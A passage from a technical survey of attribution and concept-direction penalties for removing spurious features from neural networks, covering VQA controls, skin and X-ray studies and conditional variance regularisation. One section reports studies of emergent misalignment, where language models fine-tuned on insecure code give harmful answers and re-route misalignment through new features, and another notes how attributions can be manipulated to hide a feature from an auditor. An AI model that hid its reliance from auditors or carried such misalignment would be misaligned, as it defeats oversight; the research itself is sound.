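| CDEP | 76.7% | 87.9% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
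| HINT | 58.2% | 87.7% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 87.5% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

On the skin data, the penalties lowered the wrong-region share but left accuracy flat. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower share as evidence that the methods work even where accuracy does not show it, but it seems to be only weak evidence. The flat accuracy is also weak evidence against the penalties, because they had removed all images with patches from the skin test set. It therefore contained no malignant lesion beside a patch and could not show the benefit that matters most. After they penalised the patches, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted dark corners, which may be another spurious feature in these images.

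They also switched each method on after 50 epochs of ordinary training, when the network already relied on the squares. All the methods except CDEP and the influence penalty could still correct this. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks, considerably fewer than the number of counterexamples required.

### Gains from meaningless masks

If an attribution penalty helps because it moves attribution to the right place, it should not help when its mask marks the wrong place. The best-known test comes from visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about an image. Such networks often answer from the question alone. If "white" is the usual answer to questions about colour in the training data, for example, a network can do well on those questions without the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by making the frequency of each answer to each type of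 question differ between training and testing.

Two methods that use human importance scores for image regions, HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points. Both measure an answer's sensitivity to a region by summing the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to the region's features. The original form of HINT penalises the network when it ranks the regions differently from people. SCR penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, and also when the region that most affects the correct answer affects wrong answers even more.

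Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both with meaningless scores:

| Importance scores | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No method applied | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Human scores inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

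The differences between the kinds of scores were not statistically significant, and any two versions of a method were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of the questions, so the second claim failed. The first claim held weakly. The share of correct answers that depended mainly on a region outside the three most relevant was lower with the human scores than with the others, but it was still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR.

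Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, which suggests the networks had partly unlearned which answers were common. That helps when the common answers change. On the ordinary version of the dataset, where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the importance scores with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. This penalty gave a test accuracy of 48.9% when applied to only 1% of the training examples.

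CDEP has the same problem. Friedrich and colleagues gave each method misplaced masks, which covered a blank part of the image and touched neither the digit nor the grey square. On Decoy MNIST, CDEP gained 17.8 points with these masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its success there depended very little on where the mask was. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 points with misplaced masks and 19.9 with correct ones, as a method that uses the mask should. It also worked almost as well with masks that covered only half of the square as with complete ones. The influence penalty lost 22 points with misplaced masks.

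A random mask should give some improvement, because it acts like weight decay. In the toy model, marking inputs by coin toss gave about half the improvement of the correct mask. A researcher who compared the correct mask only with an unpenalised model would attribute the whole improvement to marking the right inputs.

### Replies to the random-cue result

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accept the finding about the older methods but show that human importance scores can help. Besides the correct answer, their loss rewards four things: a correct answer from the relevant regions alone, an uncertain answer from the irrelevant regions alone, no attribution on irrelevant regions, and attributions that agree with the human scores. On shifted questions about computer-generated scenes, accuracy was 36.8% without the extra terms, 43.8% with them, and 33.3% when random scores replaced the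 human ones. The pattern was the same on two collections of real photographs, but the gains were smaller. HINT and SCR did not clearly beat the unpenalised network on any of the three datasets.

But this does not support the second claim in its simple form, because the full method lowered the rank correlation between the network's attributions and the human scores from 0.29 to 0.23 while raising accuracy by seven points. Ying and colleagues argue that agreement matters only where an explanation is faithful, meaning that the network keeps its confidence when it sees only the highlighted regions and loses it when they are missing. Among the predictions with the most faithful explanations, accuracy ranged from about 12.5% where agreement with people was lowest to about 90% where it was highest. With unfaithful explanations, agreement was essentially unrelated to accuracy. These are correlations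 across predictions, so they don't show that agreement caused the correct answers.

They also tested whether scores for using the right evidence predict how well a network will do under a shift. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted questions, and adding the right-evidence scores did not improve the correlation (0.85).

A different objection is that the tests themselves were faulty. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) points out that these networks receive a list of objects that a detector has found in the image, not the image itself. In GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, the list contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. For the rest, the network could not learn to rely on the missing objects. More than half of the objects that the usual procedure marks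 as relevant are also irrelevant.

One study added the missing objects to the training data, marked the relevant ones precisely, and tested only on questions whose evidence was complete. With these changes, the gain from VisFIS on shifted questions grew from 0.9 points to 6.3. The gain was 3.9 points when the missing objects were added but the older, cruder marking was kept, so the content of the marks seems to matter. On a second dataset, with looser annotations and more commonsense questions, the corrections did not consistently help.

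*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examines whether networks that answer shifted questions correctly rely on the relevant objects. On shifted GQA questions, one standard network was right 44.6% of the time, and about two-thirds of its correct answers did not properly depend on those objects. The proportion was nearly the same for a stronger network. Higher accuracy on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the relevant objects, because reversing one correlation leaves others in place.

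*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) applies the control with random marks to text. Its method uses gradients to find words that a classifier relies on too heavily. When the new domain was tweets, performance dropped by 0.244 with this selection and by 0.261 with randomly chosen words, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.020. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs, although the paper calls the selection critical. There was no clear difference on film, product and hotel reviews.

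### Changing the explanation instead of the network

A penalty may also lower the attribution without changing what the network relies on. The step function h(s) from the earlier sections shows this for gradients. The opposite can happen too. If s is +1 with a patch and −1 without one, add to the network's score the term

a · (s³ − s)/2

This is zero at both values of s, so it doesn't change predictions on real photographs. But its slope is a at both values, so a network that doesn't use the patch seems to depend on it heavily if a is large.

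A developer could hide a feature from an auditor by choosing *a* to cancel a real gradient. Training could also produce something like *h(s)* without anyone intending it, since that lowers the penalty too. The attribution that the penalty targets is therefore the worst one for checking the result.

The six-method comparison contains signs of what Friedrich and colleagues describe as overfitting to the explainer. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty reduced the wrong-region share from 23% to 0% when measured by gradients, but only from 39% to 13% by Grad-CAM and from 60% to 32% by LIME. The Grad-CAM penalty brought the share down to 1.5% by Grad-CAM and 12% by gradients. The effect partly carries over, since most scores under the other explainers also fell, but the share rose in 5 of the 54 comparisons across methods, datasets and explainers.

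A second explainer is a useful check, but it can also be wrong. On the clothing pictures, the gradient penalty restored accuracy completely, yet LIME still highlighted 27% of the square. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on no training images. The watermark helped predict the class only in the first setting, and the AUC of the networks trained in that setting fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became uninformative.

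The attribution maps hardly reflected this. In all three settings, the watermark area received about twice the average importance when a test image had a watermark, and about the average when it did not. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, while whether it had been informative or balanced in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, gave similar results. Clark and colleagues did not test penalties, but their result means that a high wrong-region share may reflect a conspicuous object rather than the network's reliance on it.

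Changing the feature itself is a more direct test. *HullProbe* (2026) does this for networks that classify ships, in a dataset where the colour of the hull matched the label. Across five methods for reducing reliance on the colour, the share of attribution on the hull varied by at most 0.05, while the effect on predictions of changing the hull's colour varied by 0.27. Attribution was therefore useful for locating the shortcut but a poor measure of how much each method had weakened it.

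### Spurious evidence inside the mask

A third possible explanation for the X-ray results is that attribution moves to the correct organ, but the network still uses that organ to identify the hospital. It can do this because hospitals use different equipment and settings, which affect how the lungs and heart appear as well as the edges of the image. This explanation requires neither regularisation nor a misleading explainer. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods is guaranteed to remove a spurious feature inside the mask. They add that filters learned inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it, which may be why penalised networks still highlight the background.

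Networks trained on masked images never saw an intact background, yet their AUC was 0.77 with the hospital correlation and 0.90 without it. The remaining gap hints at how much hospital information the masking fails to remove. It must come from inside the circle or from something that survives the shuffling. Shuffling destroys the background's layout but keeps all its brightness values, so a difference in overall brightness between hospitals would survive. Activation matching also fails to penalize reliance on overall brightness, because the two images it compares have the same average brightness.

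### Controls that separate the explanations

Each rival explanation predicts a different result in a suitable control experiment.

| Control | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Train with random or irrelevant masks, tuning λ as carefully as for the real ones | An equal gain points to generic regularisation |
| Use the same masks to alter the images, with no attribution in the loss | An equal gain means that the mask helps but the attribution penalty adds nothing |
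| Measure attribution with a method that the penalty did not use | A fall only under the penalised method points to a changed explanation |
| Change the spurious feature in test images and count the changed predictions | Many changes mean that the network still relies on it |
| Train a separate network to predict the spurious feature from inside the mask | Success means that the mask cannot exclude the feature |

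Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training set, since it should not fall much if the network has learned to use the right evidence. They favour synthetic data too, because the relevant region is then known for every example. Researchers can also build networks whose reliance on particular evidence is known, as *GridVQA-X* does, and then check whether an explainer can distinguish them.

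Few studies of attribution penalties run more than one or two of these controls. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, include both the second and the third. Their method divides an image into regions and searches for a small set that supports the prediction. A set S scores highly if the network is confident when it sees only S and loses confidence when S is missing:

F(S) = p(y | only S) + 1 − p(y | all but S)

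If the highest-ranked region lies outside the box a person drew, the loss reduces that region's score. It also discourages any further gain from lower-ranked regions outside the box. Unlike the 2017 method, it does not penalize other background regions. Because the score depends on the effect of removing regions, a function that is merely flat around each training image does not satisfy the loss.

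For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained networks that used the same boxes without an attribution loss, for example by pasting the boxed object onto a random background. They also measured the results with attribution methods not used in training. Accuracy and agreement with the boxes both improved, and in most cases agreement also improved under these independent methods. They do not present this as proof that the networks rely on the right evidence. The boxes may leave out legitimate features, and agreement between an attribution map and a box does not show what caused the prediction.

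## Penalising concept directions in hidden layers

Some spurious features, such as overall brightness, have no fixed position in the input that a mask could mark. A texture depends on how neighbouring pixels vary together, and the political slant of a text comes from many words at once. In a hidden layer, however, adding such a feature to any input may move the activations in roughly the same direction. This *concept direction* can then represent the feature, and a penalty can discourage the network from responding to movement along it.

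Most features do not correspond to a fixed direction in pixel space, so the method relies on the network's earlier layers to map each one to a fixed direction in a hidden layer. Brightness is an exception. Its direction in pixel space is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and the derivative along it is the sum of the pixel gradients.

### From labelled examples to a penalty

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, developed this penalty for image classifiers. They split the network at a chosen layer, so that f(x) = g(a(x)), where a(x) is the representation at that layer and g is everything after it. The procedure has four steps:

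1. Label some examples according to whether they contain the spurious feature. One yes-or-no label per example is enough, and nobody has to draw an outline.
2. Compute a(x) for these examples and fit a direction v that points from those without the feature to those with it.
3. Freeze the chosen layer and all earlier ones, so that v keeps its meaning.
4. Fine-tune the remaining layers on the prediction error plus λ · (∇_a g(a(x)) · v)².

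The term in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along v. The penalty is similar to the 2017 one, but it uses hidden activations instead of pixels and a direction instead of a mask.

For a classifier with several classes, the penalty becomes (Σ_k m_k·d_k)², where d_k is the derivative of class k's score along v and the user chooses the numbers m_k. If every m_k were 1, a rise in one class's score could cancel a fall in another's, and neither would add to the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore draw each m_k at random from −1 and +1 for every example, which makes the average penalty Σ_k d_k². The user can also set m_k to zero for all classes but one. The network can then learn to ignore a timestamp when it recognises a fish, and still use similar digits to recognise a digital clock.

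The backward pass for the penalty only has to reach the chosen layer. On VGG-16, the method increased training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty.

The derivative is still local, so this penalty may also fail to rule out the step function h(s) if g contains ReLU units, as it does in VGG-16. If g is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so a zero derivative along v means that no movement along v, however large, changes the output.

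### Choosing the direction

Kim and colleagues introduced concept directions in 2018 as "concept activation vectors". They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of inputs that contain the concept from those of inputs that don't, and used the classifier's weights as the direction. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues argue that these weights show how best to detect a concept, which can differ from how the concept changes the activations. They recommend using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept instead.

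For example, suppose that a layer has two units:

a₁ = t + z + noise

a₂ = z + noise

Here t is +1 if a skin photograph has a patch and −1 if it does not, and z measures how irregular the lesion's border is. Suppose z and the two noise terms are Gaussian, z has variance 1 and is independent of t, and each noise term has variance 0.1. Adding a patch changes only a₁, so the true direction is (1, 0). The best linear classifier for patches uses a₂ to subtract the border's contribution from a₁, so its weights are proportional to (1.1, −1), which is 42° away from the true direction. The difference between the averages for photographs with and without patches is (2, 0), which points in the true direction.

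With this error, the penalty can be zero even when the network's output depends on the patch. If g has weights (1, 1.1), its derivative along (1.1, −1) is zero, yet adding a patch changes its output by 2. With the correct direction, the penalty is zero only if the weight on a₁ is zero. The network then has to use a₂, which measures only the border.

The difference between averages works here because the border is independent of the patch. But in the skin photographs, patches appear only beside benign lesions, which tend to have more regular borders. Suppose z averages −0.5 with a patch and +0.5 without one. Both fitting methods then give the direction (1, −1), which mixes the patch with the core evidence. A network with equal weights on a₁ and a₂ has zero penalty but still responds to patches.

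It is better to compare benign photographs that have patches with benign photographs that don't. If the borders in the two groups are alike on average, the difference between the groups' averages is again (2, 0). Dreyer and colleagues make this comparison, fitting v only on examples of the class that contains the spurious feature.

Concepts may still occur together within a class. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlap in networks that classify photographs of celebrities, even when computed as differences between averages. They fit all the directions together and add a loss ‖CCᵀ − I‖², where the rows of C are the directions. This loss is zero when the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. In their tests, the directions became almost perpendicular and separated examples with and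 without each concept nearly as well as before. But the true directions may not be perpendicular. In the two-unit example, the patch moves the activations along (1, 0) and the border along (1, 1), so forcing a right angle would distort at least one of these directions.

To measure how accurate fitted directions are, Dreyer and colleagues added an artificial feature to images and recorded how the activations changed. On VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the fitted direction and the average change was above 0.9 when the direction was the difference between averages, and below 0.6 when it came from classifier weights. In these tests, heatmaps of where each direction responded looked equally sensible, so a user could not have used them to tell which direction was worse.

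More accurate directions usually led to better corrections. Pahde and colleagues put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs in a training set, then tested a ResNet-18 on images that all had timestamps. Accuracy was 54% without a penalty, at most 60% when the penalised direction came from a classifier, and 73% when it was the difference between averages. But when the spurious feature was the brightness of hand X-rays, one of the classifier directions did better on the same network, with 74% accuracy against 67% for the difference between averages.

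Pahde and colleagues also tested the method on images with the real coloured patches pasted on. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 82% without the penalty to 79% with the penalty using the difference between averages, while ResNet-18's stayed at 79%. They note that the patches had little effect on these two networks even without the penalty, and that the automatic masks used for pasting contained errors. On VGG-16, the share of attribution on the patch fell from 0.51 to 0.31, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a change in predictions.

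### Penalising a direction or removing it

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, had already used concept directions to correct networks without a penalty. In their projection method, a fixed extra step replaces the activations a with

a − v(v·a) + v(v·ā)

where v has length 1 and ā is the average activation of examples without the feature. Every example then has the same value along v. This removes the direction altogether and needs no retraining. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the strong assumption that every other concept lies at right angles to v.

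Their augmentation method instead moves the activations of all classes to a value typical of examples with the feature, then fine-tunes the network on the result so that the feature no longer predicts the label. They were wary of adding an explanation term to the loss, because a network's attributions can change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same.

Dreyer and colleagues compared both methods with their own penalty and with the 2017 penalty. They used three networks and four spurious features:

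- higher brightness in a fifth of the hand X-rays from one age group
- a text message hidden in the least significant bits of roughly a tenth of the melanoma photographs, which people can hardly see
- a timestamp on half of the ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish
- collars in photographs of celebrities, which are naturally less common among people with blonde hair.

For the first three, they added the feature to every test image, and for the last, they tested on photographs with collars. The table gives accuracy on these images, averaged over the three networks, and the average change in accuracy on ordinary test images.

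| Method | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar | Change on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 46.8% | 51.5% | 49.9% | 66.5% | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 49.1% | 57.5% | 55.9% | 80.5% | −0.6 points |
| Projection | 61.1% | 46.2% | 59.6% | 60.1% | −11.4 points |
| Augmentation | 60.2% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 71.3% | −1.7 points |
| Penalty on the direction | 74.1% | 67.9% | 65.8% | 81.8% | −1.8 points |

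The concept penalty had the greatest advantage on brightness, where the mask for the input-gradient penalty had to cover the whole image. On collars, which have a definite position, the two penalties did equally well within the uncertainty of the test. Projection was unreliable. It worked well for VGG-16 on the X-rays, but it reduced an EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on ordinary skin photographs from 84% to 20%. The later layers may have relied on core evidence along v, and projection gives them no chance to adapt.

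The penalty can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. The EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on skin photographs and 4.6 on celebrity photographs. Dreyer and colleagues expect such losses when the spurious feature shares a direction with useful ones, and they found that a very large λ reduced accuracy on images with and without the spurious feature.

A small derivative along v does not guarantee that the network ignores the feature. For the ResNet-18 trained on skin photographs, the penalty reduced the average size of the derivative by about 99%, but the network's accuracy was still 71% with the hidden message and 79% without it. The message probably also changed the activations in directions other than v.

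Only the penalties could restrict the correction to one class. Projection and augmentation made VGG-16 worse at recognising classes related to the timestamp, such as digital clocks. Applying the penalty only to the tench score hardly changed accuracy on those classes.

### Correcting named properties of objects

Some networks have hidden values that already represent named concepts, so there is no need to fit a direction for each concept. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) uses a network that first describes an image as a set of objects with properties such as shape and colour, then uses this description to classify the image. The user can mark a property of an object as irrelevant, and a penalty discourages the network from relying on it.

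Suppose every large cube in one class happens to be grey. A heatmap would highlight the cube whether the network relied on its shape or its colour, but an explanation in terms of properties distinguishes the two. A user can therefore give the feedback that colour is irrelevant, which Shao and colleagues said their influence penalty could not handle. *Right for the Right Concept* reports that on CLEVR-Hans, a collection of images with misleading properties of this kind, these explanations exposed spurious features that heatmaps could not identify, and that the feedback made it possible to correct the network.

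The approach needs a vocabulary that includes the spurious feature. If the vocabulary covers only shape and colour, nobody can mark the scene's overall brightness as spurious. The first part of the network must also recognise the properties correctly, and it may fail to do so on images that differ from its training images.

### Fine-tuning language models

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a spurious correlation. Every training example combines the task with the persona of a malicious programmer, so nothing in the data separates the two. When the training data presented the same insecure code as educational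 material, the misalignment did not appear.

Fel and colleagues penalise attributions to hidden directions in language models, but several other methods remove directions instead. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, people choose directions for unwanted concepts, and the program deletes those directions from the hidden activations during fine-tuning. The model cannot reduce its training loss by using the deleted directions, so fine-tuning does not push it to start relying on them. The method adds no penalty to the loss, so it has no λ.

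Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the original model may have a legitimate use for the deleted concept. Their method, GRASP, removes a direction from the weight updates and leaves the activations alone. It begins with an ordinary fine-tuning run using LoRA, which learns a simple change ΔW to each weight matrix. The strongest component of ΔW has the form pqᵀ, where p and q are its leading singular vectors. The program then discards the first run and starts again, subtracting from every gradient G its component along pqᵀ:

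G − ⟨G, pqᵀ⟩·pqᵀ

The method does not require labels for the unwanted concept. It assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and much more strongly than the task does. It also assumes that the task pushes them in many directions because it involves many skills. For a simple task, the strongest component might be the task itself, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component before removing it.

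GRASP was tested on a model with 32 billion parameters. The goal was for the model to keep its ability to write insecure code without being misaligned in other contexts.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code when the task calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
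| Labelled direction removed from gradients, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction removed from gradients, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The first column excludes incoherent answers. The figures for concept ablation seem to come from the original paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The comparison between one and two epochs is more informative, because misalignment returned as training continued. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the persona along new directions.

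GRASP gave less complete results in other tests. In a small model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. Deleting the same directions from the activations during training reduced them only to 1.3%, but that model followed the medical task more closely. In another test, training on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics from 0.34 to 0.47. With GRASP, it was 0.40. The quality of the financial advice was 0.99 on a five-point scale with GRASP, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 for the original model.

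Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a true penalty. They start from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, and look for features whose average activation differs between the original model and a misaligned one. They keep a feature only if strengthening it makes the original model misaligned and weakening it repairs the misaligned model. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is the average of

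max(z − z₀, 0)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model during fine-tuning and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The feature may stay as active as it was, and only an increase adds to the loss. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases. Unlike the penalty of Dreyer and colleagues, this one applies to the activation itself, whether or not the output depends on it.

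A strong penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. But misalignment returned under prolonged training here too, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had rerouted it through other features or layers.

Early stopping is a simpler way to avoid the problem and a natural baseline for all these methods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that, on average, models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In 71% of cases, stopping in time avoided misalignment altogether and kept at least 90% of task performance. The paper reports a better trade-off with concept ablation, but that method requires interpretability work on each model.

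### When one direction can stand for a feature

Methods that use a fitted direction all assume that the network represents the feature linearly, so that adding the feature to any input shifts the activations the same way. This is only roughly true. Dreyer and colleagues found that fitted directions matched the average shift much better than the shifts of individual images. For instance, adding a black timestamp to a dark background barely changed the activations.

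Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, also rely on linear representation but do not need to know the spurious direction. They train a linear classifier on a fixed representation. It favours high-variance directions, because a small weight there has a large effect, and spurious features often lie along these directions. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

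In the simulation, the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of the training examples and has five times the scale of the core feature. With whitening and many examples and noise features, the formula gives weights of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, after allowing for the difference in scale. This result assumes the two features are equally noisy. In the toy model from the first section, the style feature gets more weight because it is less noisy. Least squares makes the same predictions before and after whitening, so whitening would not help there.

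The spurious concept must also be separable from the core ones, or removing its influence will remove useful evidence, and concepts that are separable in one layer may not be in another. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer in their main tests and describe the choice of layer as an open question. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, found that correcting different layers of a ResNet-18 gave very different results and that no layer was best in every case. They take pairs of images with and without the spurious feature and use integrated gradients between the two to estimate which layer is most responsible for the feature's effect. They then edit that layer's weights so that the image with the feature produces the same activations as the one without it. This replaces the unwanted association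 directly, with no penalty, and a single pair can be enough. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one weight, by an amount that the user can adjust to neutralise the feature partly or completely.

The direction v must also continue to represent the spurious feature during training. Freezing the earlier layers ensures this, but also prevents them from learning better core features. If these layers could change, they might shift the spurious feature to a different direction, where the penalty would no longer apply to it. A user could recompute v from time to time, but this would require processing the labelled examples again.

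Finally, someone has to recognise the feature in enough examples to fit the direction. If every benign photograph had a patch and no malignant one did, it would be impossible to compare photographs with and without a patch within one class, and the fitted direction would mix the patch with the diagnosis. If the training examples have attribute labels and include some of each combination of attribute and class, a penalty can instead match whole distributions of representations, which does not require the feature to lie along a single direction.

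## Penalising variation between images of the same object

Someone must recognise the spurious feature before they can draw a mask or fit a concept direction. A researcher who has not recognised it may still know that several images show the same object. If a network classifies one photograph of a lesion as benign and another of the same lesion as malignant, it must be responding to something other than the lesion. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, turned this idea into conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), a penalty that grows when the network's outputs differ between images of the same object.

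Groups of such images can be repeated photographs of one person, several scans of one patient, neighbouring frames of a video, or an image and an altered copy of it. Only a small fraction of the training images need to belong to a group.

### Where style comes from

CoRe relies on a causal model of how images arise:

1. The label (such as "malignant") and the identity of the object (this patient's lesion) together determine the core features, such as the shape of the border.
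2. The style features, such as brightness or the presence of a patch, depend on the label, the identity, random noise and outside interventions. A hospital that buys a new camera intervenes on style.
3. The core and style features together produce the image.

Interventions can change the style features but not the core ones. Once the label and identity are fixed, the core features are fixed, so any remaining variation between images must come from the style features. The researcher therefore doesn't need to name, locate or label the style features, or know which hospital or camera each image came from.

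The choice of groups therefore determines what counts as style. For example, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an essential part of an elephant. A user who groups a photograph of an elephant with a recoloured copy is treating its colour as style.

### The penalty

Two images belong to the same group if they share both the label and the identity. When the task is to detect glasses, photographs of a person wearing glasses form one group and photographs of the same person without them form another, because the output should differ between the two. An image with no known partner forms a group of its own. With m groups G_1, …, G_m, CoRe minimises

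prediction error + λ · (1/m) Σ_j (1/|G_j|) Σ_{i in G_j} (f(x_i) − μ_j)²

Here f(x_i) is the network's output for image i, and μ_j is the average output over group j. The penalty is the variance of the output within each group, averaged over the groups. A group with only one image contributes zero. For classifiers, f is usually the score before the softmax.

The penalty has three variants, which use the standard deviation instead of the variance, the prediction loss instead of the output, or both. In a test with 289 training images, the original penalty and its variants had error rates between 15.1% and 15.6%, compared with 18.1% without a penalty. The differences between the four versions were not statistically significant.

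The penalty compares outputs for images that may be far apart, so it can detect the step function h(s) that the gradient penalty misses. If one photograph of a lesion has a patch and another does not, h(s) is +1 for the first and −1 for the second, so the variance is 1.

Training needs only ordinary backpropagation, because the penalty contains no input derivative. But the images in a group must be in the same training batch. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen keep them together when they shuffle the data, and note that training is harder when groups are so rare that some batches contain none.

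### Groups in the toy model

Suppose that each group in the toy model contains examples with the same y and the same c, but with independent noise in s. The score w_c·c + w_s·s then varies within a group only because of the noise in s, which has variance 0.25. The penalty is therefore λ·0.25·w_s², and the solution is

w_s = 2/(3 + λ)

w_c = (1 + λ)/(6 + 2λ)

(With pairs, the formula for CoRe gives half this penalty on average, because it divides by the size of the group. Doubling λ makes up for this.)

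For a linear model, the two penalties differ only in scale. The gradient penalty was λ·w_s², so a weight of 40 on the CoRe penalty gives the same model as a weight of 10 on the gradient penalty. However, CoRe doesn't require the user to identify s as the spurious feature.

Grouping by class alone gives a very different result. Both c and s then vary within a group, so the penalty is λ(w_c² + 0.25·w_s²). The average squared error is

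(1 − w_c − w_s)² + w_c² + 0.25·w_s²

so the penalty just multiplies the last two terms by 1 + λ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

(1 + λ)·w_c = 1 − w_c − w_s = (1 + λ)·0.25·w_s

and therefore w_s = 4·w_c for every λ. A larger λ shrinks both weights, but the sign of the score never changes, so the model makes the same predictions as it would without a penalty.

Real groups often fall between these two cases. For instance, two photographs of a lesion taken from different angles may show slightly different borders. If c varies within groups with variance v, the ratio w_s/w_c is 4(1 + λv)/(1 + λ), which approaches 4v as λ grows. The table shows the models that a very large λ would produce.

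| What varies within a group | w_s/w_c | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s only | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| s, and c with variance 0.1 | 0.4 | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| s, and c with variance 0.25 | 1 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| s, and c with variance 1 (grouping by class) | 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| c only | no weight on c | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The case in the last row is worse than using no penalty. It could arise if all the photographs of each lesion came from one session with the same camera and lighting. Only the lesion's appearance would then vary within a group, so the penalty would push the network towards the style features.

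### What the theory guarantees

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two theorems about CoRe. One deals with arbitrarily large changes in style, for a logistic regression that takes the image as input. It makes three main assumptions:

- Style enters the image linearly. The image is a function of the core features plus W·S, where S lists the q style features and W is a fixed matrix that gives each of them a distinct effect.
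- Within groups, style varies in every direction in which it might later shift.
- There are at least q grouped examples, counting every image in a group except the first.

Under these assumptions, as the training set grows, the worst-case loss of CoRe with an infinite λ approaches the lowest that any logistic regression could achieve. The unpenalised model's worst-case loss is infinite.

In the proof, the difference between two images in the same group is W times a difference in style. An infinite penalty forces the two images to have the same score, so the model's weights must be perpendicular to their difference. Once there are q independent differences, they span all the style directions, so no change in style can affect the score. Without the penalty, the weights almost certainly have some component along a style direction, and a large enough shift in that direction makes the score arbitrarily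 wrong.

The number of groups needed therefore depends on the number of style features, not the size of the image. If only brightness varied, a single pair of images could in principle be enough. But many kinds of style, such as rotation, don't affect the image linearly, and a deep network could treat the grouped images alike without doing the same for images outside the groups.

The other theorem shows how to choose λ for small shifts, using the version of the penalty based on the standard deviation of the loss. Suppose a single style feature has standard deviation σ within groups and later shifts by k standard deviations. If the shift is small, the loss changes by at most about k·σ·|slope|, where the slope is the rate at which the loss changes with the style feature. The standard deviation of the loss within a group is about σ·|slope|. The worst-case loss is therefore roughly the ordinary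 loss plus k times the penalty, so λ should equal k.

In the theorem, the size of a shift is ξ = k², which gives λ = √ξ. To guard against a shift of half a standard deviation, for example, the user would set λ to 0.5. The result holds approximately when the loss is smooth, the shift and the variation within groups are both small, and data is unlimited.

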